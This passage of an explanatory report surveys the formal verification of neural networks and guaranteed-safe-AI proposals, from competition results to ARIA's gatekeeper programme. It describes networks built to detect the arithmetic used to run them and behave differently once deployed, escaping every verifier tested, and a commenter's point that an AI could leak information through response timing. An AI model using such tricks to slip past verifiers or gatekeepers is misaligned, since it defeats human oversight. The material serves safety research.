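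Singh and colleagues also report that α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on ResNet50 and out of time on VGG-16, although it had proved every VGG-16 property in the competition. These results are compatible because the tests used different hardware and different sets of input changes. They show that whether a network can be verified depends heavily on the property and the machine.

### Small transformers and language models

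The competition's ViT benchmark consists of two transformers, one with two layers and one with three. They have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and classify small photographs with about 60 per cent accuracy. The designers made them narrow and replaced the usual rescaling step with one that is easier to bound. Each of the benchmark's 200 properties states that a photograph's classification stays the same when every colour value changes by up to 1 part in 255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of these properties and Vibecheck proved 111.

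The tool ACT reported proofs of all 200. No other tool's results contradicted this, but the designers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, so this benchmark would rarely expose an unsound verifier. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks. Its result here may be right, but anyone verifying a successor AI shouldn't rely on it without certificates.

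Liu and colleagues tested BuFFeT, their method for tightening the bounds on attention, on ten models that classify whether a review is positive. Eight are transformers with one to six layers. The other two are versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model whose four layers contain about 4.6 million weights. In each of 1,400 tasks, the verifier searched for the largest distance at which it could prove that moving one word's vector in any direction would not change the classification.

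BuFFeT made little difference on one-layer models, but its advantage grew with depth because each layer adds looseness that it can remove. With six layers, the slower version certified distances up to 3.6 times those of the earlier method by Shi and colleagues, and on TinyBERT up to about 2.7 times. The table gives average times for finding the largest certified distance, on reviews from two datasets.

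| Model and reviews | Earlier method | Faster BuFFeT | Slower BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers, film reviews | 11.4 s | 12.6 s | 973.5 s |
| Six layers, Yelp reviews | 8.1 s | 9.4 s | 673.4 s |
| TinyBERT, film reviews | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281.1 s |
| TinyBERT, Yelp reviews | 2.3 s | 3.3 s | 175.4 s |

These proofs concern vectors, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the region around a word's vector may contain few other real words. A larger certified distance shows that the bounds are tighter, but the proof may not cover many more changes that someone could type.

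DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters in 61 layers, almost 150,000 times the number of weights in TinyBERT's layers. It can read texts of up to 128,000 tokens, while the verifiers in these tests handled short reviews in which one word could vary.

The gap in input regions may be harder to close than the gap in size. A rule such as "never help anyone build a weapon" covers every possible text, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only query the model has to try every text in the worst case. A verifier that reads the weights can bound many texts at once, but it needs a description that fits them. A box around the vectors of one sentence is a poor description of "all requests for help with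 a weapon", since two such requests may have no words in common.

### Spreading the work over several GPUs

A verifier usually needs far more memory than the network it analyses. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of dividing the work between two graphics processors (GPUs).

The first divides both the weights and the linear bounds. It cut peak memory on one very wide network from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes, but on deeper networks it gave the looser bounds described earlier. The second keeps half of each layer's weights on each GPU and assembles a layer only when the verifier needs it. This left the bounds unchanged and cut peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks.

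The second method saved almost no memory during branch and bound, because the weights no longer took up most of it. The verifier stores a separate slope α for every unit in every case it is processing. For a digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes took about 1.5 gigabytes. Verifying one of the ViT transformers, which has 0.3 megabytes of weights, took about a gigabyte on each GPU.

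A verifier can save memory by processing fewer cases at a time. On the digit classifier, reducing the batch from 4,096 cases to 512 lowered peak memory from 1,537 to 212 megabytes, but the verifier then needs more batches to complete the same search. Vorobyov and Ilyushin propose dividing the slopes between GPUs as a next step. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's weights alone take 671 gigabytes, so a verifier with a similar overhead would need a very large cluster just to hold its slopes.

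### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

Most proofs about neural networks describe exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds every result. Rounding makes the order of operations matter. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again, because representable numbers of that size are 8 apart. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1.

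Careful verifiers round each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so their intervals contain the exact answer, but not necessarily what the deployed network computes. For example, a verifier that does a subtraction before an addition can get the interval [1, 1], which is correct for real numbers, while a deployed network that does the addition first outputs 0 because of rounding.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) exploited this gap by building networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic used to run them and behave differently when deployed. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They also proved that interval analysis and its variants have this weakness even when these methods bound the exact output correctly, and argued that bounding the deployed output takes much more computation.

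Earlier rounds of the competition accepted counterexamples that met the constraints only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as right. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input has to meet its constraints exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input using a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample overrules any claimed proof. If the output violates it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the result can't count against a proof.

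Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference run also rounds its results. The compromise makes the competition's verdicts reproducible on one set-up, but a network deployed on other hardware may still behave differently.

Unlike the competition's organisers, a system building a successor can fix the precision and order of every sum in the deployed network and have the checker analyse exactly that computation. GPUs get some of their speed from rearranging sums, so fixing their order could make the successor slower. The system could instead require a safety margin larger than any possible rounding error, but it would have to calculate that error for the particular network, because large weights can magnify a tiny difference.

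### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a network has learned. If that algorithm is known, a verifier may be able to skip most cases. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained one-layer transformers to find the largest number in a short list, then proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

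The most direct proof runs the network on every possible list. This gives the exact accuracy, but takes almost 17 million runs for lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each. The transformers pay most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. A shorter proof can establish these two facts from small combinations of numbers, then use them to derive the result for whole lists. It uses the worst case for everything it leaves out, so the bound is looser.

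Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more faithful account of its algorithm gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was small deviations in the weights that fit no pattern. A proof has to allow for all of them adding up in the same direction, and the total can make the bound too loose to be useful.

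A follow-up, *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024), studies a layer of ReLU units in a small transformer that does modular addition, the kind used to add hours on a clock. It interprets the layer as approximating the area under a curve with many thin rectangles, one for each unit. This interpretation makes it possible to bound the layer's error without checking every input.

Both studies concern tiny networks trained on a single mathematical task, for which people could work out the whole algorithm. The accuracy bounds aren't safety proofs, which have to cover every input. The same approach could in principle provide such a proof, but only if the worst-case deviation over all inputs were small enough.

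Heuristic arguments avoid that worst case by giving up soundness. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. Suppose 10,000 deviations each add or subtract 1. A proof has to allow for a total of 10,000, but if the signs are independent, the total is typically around 100. For a large network, such an estimate could be far more informative than any bound verifiers can compute today. But it can be wrong when the deviations are related in a way nobody has noticed, so heuristic arguments can't replace the checker, though they could help a system choose which successors to examine.

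### Extracting automata and programs

Another route is to turn the network into something that existing tools can analyse. Agarwal and colleagues aim to convert a transformer with one attention layer into a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states whose transitions carry numerical weights. They first show that attention can be computed one token at a time by keeping two running totals: the sum of the exponentials and the sum of the values weighted by those exponentials. Their construction handles one query at a time, and the query comes from the last token, so that token must be known before the computation starts.

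They then tabulate the model's output for every combination of a short beginning and a short ending, and compress the table into an automaton. The table grows very quickly, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it has more than 10 billion rows if beginnings can be up to two tokens long. Finally, they use a statistical test on samples to judge whether the model's output distribution is close to an automaton's.

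This test doesn't show that the automaton over-approximates the model. Even if the test establishes that the differences between the two sets of probabilities add up to at most 0.01, the model could produce a forbidden text in one of every 200 outputs while the automaton never produces one. The test also has a small probability of being wrong.

Extracting a program may be more useful to a system that builds successors, because the program can replace the network. *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud et al., 2024) describes MIPS, a method that converts small recurrent networks, which read their input step by step, into Python code. It succeeded on 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks. If the successor runs the extracted program, nobody has to prove that it matches the network. The checker can analyse the program by ordinary abstract interpretation, and tests can show whether it performs as well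 as the network did.

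## The model of the world and the specification that a bound needs

Even if we know every command a successor can give, we may not know what those commands will cause. The same braking command may stop a car safely on a dry road but be too weak on ice. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes specifications about inputs and outputs, which a checker can verify from the program alone, from specifications about inputs and outcomes, which also require a model of the program's surroundings. Even the proof for the tank controller used a small model of this kind, because it assumed that the heater does what the code tells it to.

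### Bounding a controller and its surroundings together

Closed-loop reachability over-approximates a controller together with the physical system it controls, which engineers call the plant. The loop is closed because each command changes the plant's state, and that state is the controller's next input. A differential equation usually describes the plant. The controller reads the state at regular intervals, say every 0.1 seconds, and holds its command until the next reading. The analysis runs as follows:

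1. Start with a set that contains every possible starting state.
2. Bound the commands the network can give for states in this set.
3. Bound every path the plant can take under those commands until the next reading, and check that none of these bounds contains a forbidden state.
4. Take the set of states at the end of the interval as the new starting set, and repeat.

Each round starts from the previous round's bound, so errors accumulate. Suppose a value x starts between −1 and 1, and at every step the controller subtracts half of x. The real value halves each time. An interval analysis that doesn't track how the command depends on x bounds the command only between −0.5 and 0.5, so it bounds the next value between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps its bounds are about −58 and 58, while the real value is within 0.001 of zero. An analysis that records the command as −0.5x computes the next value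 as exactly 0.5x. Several tools track such dependencies with Taylor models, which describe the state as a polynomial in the starting values plus a small interval for the error.

The result covers only the rounds the analysis completes. But if the plant's equation doesn't change with time and the set of states after some round lies inside the original starting set, the same bounds apply again from there on. The analysis has then found a post-fixpoint, and the proof covers unlimited time.

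### The 2026 results for neural controllers

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify physical systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents its results for neural controllers. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, some with several variants. CORA proved 14 of the 23 variants it tried, found violations in 7 and left 2 undecided. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN, proved 14 of 22, and JuliaReach proved 11 of 17. The fourth tool, immrax, tried only six.

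The table gives the time each tool took for a proof.

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car keeps a safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead brakes | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| A quadrotor drone reaches a set altitude and stays there, over 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | Undecided |
| A double pendulum with the "less robust" controller stays within limits for 1 s | Undecided | 67 s | 825 s |
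| A robot avoids an obstacle and reaches its goal in 6 s, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
| The same robot, trained on sets of states | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| A spacecraft obeys a speed limit for 40 s while docking | Undecided | No result | Undecided |

Training the robot on whole sets of states, which resembles certified training, made CORA's proof about 180 times faster. Splitting the starting states helped with other tasks. For example, CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's starting states into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor property only after its users shrank each starting range to a hundredth of its width.

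The docking spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the other craft. The spacecraft's simulated runs look stable, but the bound CORA computes on them grows out of control.

None of these controllers has more than a thousand neurons, and the largest networks that verifiers have handled in isolation have far more. The proved, refuted and undecided cases were almost the same as in 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

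Each proof also depends on the details of the model. In the car benchmark, the car ahead brakes in one prescribed way, so the proof doesn't cover a driver who brakes harder. The result can also depend on how the controller's timing is modelled. Three tools proved that a single pendulum stays within its limits when the controller reads the pendulum's state every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, modelled the controller as reacting continuously and found a violation.

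### When people are part of the model

One ARCH-COMP benchmark has a human pilot in the control loop. VerticalCAS, a set of nine small networks, advises the pilot once a second on how to avoid another aircraft. The pilot can often choose among three accelerations that follow the advice. The specification requires the two aircraft to stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten steps, whatever the pilot chooses.

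Some tools can't follow all these choices efficiently, so the organisers let them assume a particular pilot. One pilot always picks the middle acceleration, and another always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. For a case where the pilot's aircraft starts about 130 feet above the other and is descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the first pilot stays safe and found a violation for the second. Even a proof for the second pilot might not cover every pilot, because a choice that keeps the aircraft further apart now could lead to different advice and a worse position later.

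Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. This is sound if the set contains what people actually do, but it becomes much less useful as the set grows.

Suppose a successor can send any text to the staff of a laboratory, and the specification forbids the release of a dangerous virus. If the model allows for the staff doing anything physically possible, they might release the virus after any message, or after none. The checker would then reject even a successor that does nothing.

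Designers could instead limit how much the successor adds to the risk. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) gives the example of bounding the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. But if the model allows any probability from 0 to 1 in both cases, the difference could be anything from −1 to 1, and the bound still excludes nothing. To get a useful bound, the designers have to assume something about how text affects people, and the proof fails if that assumption is wrong.

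Limiting the text makes a weaker assumption possible. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) proposes requiring a proof that an answer is correct and that no other answer is. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. A commenter on the post turned this into a model of people in which messages totalling fewer than N bits can't manipulate anyone. Nobody knows a safe value for N, and 30 choices between answering and declining allow more than a billion different sequences. The commenter also pointed out that an AI could convey extra information by answering some questions faster than others. The method might suit a successor that solves equations, but most requests for advice have many acceptable answers.

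### Which claims a bound can prove

Over-approximation can prove that a program never does something and, when there is a deadline, that something always happens by then. In one ARCH-COMP benchmark, a vehicle has to reach a small target region within 10 seconds. JuliaReach computed a set containing every state the vehicle could be in at the 10-second mark. The whole set lay inside the target, so the vehicle always arrives in time.

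A sound over-approximation can't prove that a successor can still do something, such as heat the tank when asked. It may include behaviours in which the tank gets hot only because it includes impossible behaviours. A controller that never turns the heater on also stays within the permitted changes below 60 degrees.

Proving that a system can do something requires an under-approximation, or a stricter kind of step between blocks of states. CEGAR links two blocks if *some* state in the first can step into the second, whereas a must-transition requires that *every* state in the first can. A chain of must-transitions therefore guarantees a real run from every state in the first block.

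In the traffic light model that combines green and yellow into a block called "go", there is a must-transition from red to "go" but none from "go" to red, because green leads only to yellow. This analysis therefore can't prove that the light can return to red. Splitting the block into green and yellow solves the problem. Must-transitions miss some things the system can do, just as over-approximation raises false alarms about things it can't do.

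A single real run can also prove that a behaviour is possible. When a simulated run violates a specification, CORA computes a sound bound around that run to confirm the violation.

The claim that a successor does better than its predecessor compares two programs. Suppose the old program earns x, the new one earns x + 1, and x lies between 0 and 10. Bounding each program separately puts the old earnings in [0, 10] and the new ones in [1, 11]. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which program earns more. An analysis of both programs together can subtract one expression from the other and find that the difference is always 1. Claims that relate several runs are called hyperproperties, and Dalrymple and colleagues include them among possible safety specifications.

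Such a comparison must also specify what the two runs have in common. If x depends on the weather, the proof requires both programs to have the same weather. Otherwise, the model allows x = 0 for the new program and x = 10 for the old one. Only one of the programs will run, so the designers can't check this assumption by watching both.

Steinhardt's condition, that the new program's utility is eventually always higher than the old program's, compares two programs and also has no deadline. A checker can prove it by showing that the new program has higher utility in every reachable block on a cycle, but over-approximation can add cycles that don't exist, like the abstract light that stays on "go" forever. If the new program falls behind briefly in a block on such a cycle, the checker can't rule out that it stays behind forever, so it raises a false alarm.

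Replacing "eventually" with "at every step after the thousandth" gives a safety property of the two programs run side by side. This may be more practical for physical systems. A paper listed in EasyChair's *ARCH26* notes that automated verification has traditionally focused on safety and reachability, and proposes benchmarks for specifications about what eventually happens.

With or without a deadline, the proof compares utilities in the program's own model of the world, so real outcomes may differ if the model is wrong.

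### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to powerful AI in general. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. Where feasible, it should over-approximate every future effect that matters to the specification.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Ideally, a collective process would decide how much risk society accepts.
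- A verifier provides a proof or a bound on the probability of harm, relative to the world model.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would give if it worked. A system at level 0 has no explicit model, and one at level 1 uses a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts fully audit a model of causes and effects. Level 4 requires a proof that the model soundly simplifies the laws of physics, and level 5 requires the specification to hold in every possible world. Specifications range from none, through handwritten rules for limited properties, to a complete account of everything people might want.

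The guarantee can account for doubt about the model. Suppose the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε. If a system provably satisfies its specification for n steps in the model, the probability that it does so in reality is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Like the risk of wrong acceptances, this doubt compounds, so a long chain of successors would need a very reliable model or frequent checks against reality.

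The verifier can check a proof that comes with each output, as in the suggester–verifier design, so it doesn't have to analyse a large neural network. Ammann also describes a simple backup controller that can replace a capable one. The checker looks two steps ahead, and the backup takes over if the capable controller would otherwise leave the region from which the backup can recover. A parent could use this to install a successor whose planning it can't analyse, but the parent would still need a world model to find that region.

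### Criticisms and replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols and that nobody can model the most serious threats well enough to turn such proofs into guarantees about the world. NASA engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. This ruled out certain faults in the code but did not guarantee a successful landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

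Biology is even harder to model. Dickson cites a 2022 simulation that covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a good model would need detailed measurements of the starting state, and a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

Ammann replies that a model can be sound without being exact, so it may not need a complete measurement of the starting state. For a virus, one could check every protein it encodes against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair can help the virus enter a cell, it can't infect anyone. This check would also rule out some useful gene therapies, an ordinary false alarm. But it covers only one route to harm, and Dickson mentions another, inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds considers the biological modelling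 these proposals need far beyond current science.

Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, suggests an easier specification for machines that make DNA. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. This is much easier to check because the claim is about the machine's outputs instead of human bodies. But the board has to judge which sequences are safe, and the machine can't make any useful sequence the board hasn't considered.

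A specification that forbids all harm to outside systems may be impossible to write. A commenter on Dickson's post gives the example of a program that sends harmless-looking requests to a database server and triggers a bug nobody knows about. To rule this out, a proof would need a model of that server, including the bug, and of every other system the program might affect. A strict limit on which machines the program can contact avoids this problem but makes the program less useful.

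Some of Dickson's criticism targets a stronger claim than the proposal makes. Dickson describes its supporters as promising failure rates of zero, but Martínez Suñé points out that a specification may set an acceptable probability of harm. The two sides nearly agree about chatbots. Dickson argues that no model could predict whether a reply will mislead someone, and Ammann accepts that natural language is too open for this approach. She recommends it for areas that science already understands well, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

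In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds expresses frustration that supporters cite closed, well-understood areas to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. The objection seems fair for a successor that talks to people, because the proposal has no convincing model of those people. It is weaker for a successor that controls a machine through a few known channels.

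He also argues that a real guarantee would make it pointless to monitor a system while it runs. But the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and a monitor can detect errors in the model by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. This helps only if the monitor detects the mismatch while the damage is still reversible.

### ARIA's programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple started the programme, and Ammann now directs it. It began in 2024 with the aim of showing that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

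The plan has since changed twice. In an interview, ARIA (2025) said it had cancelled a project to train specialised AI for the programme because general models would probably gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for that project went to tools for writing and checking formal models. In 2026 ARIA dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. In the revised plan, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

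According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight new projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. Their targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Much of the world that matters to software is other code, and people can model code far more exactly than they can model a laboratory's staff. Such work could make the gate and the checker in a chain of successors harder to subvert, but it won't supply a model of how people respond to what a successor tells them.

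Modelling an ordinary industry can take a lot of work. To model the supply of medicines, researchers on an earlier project interviewed more than 80 people who work in the field and built a library of its processes. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, human judgement will be needed mainly for such models and for specifications. Part of the programme is developing ways for people to review both. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and Ammann has left open whether it will fund another round of applications before then.
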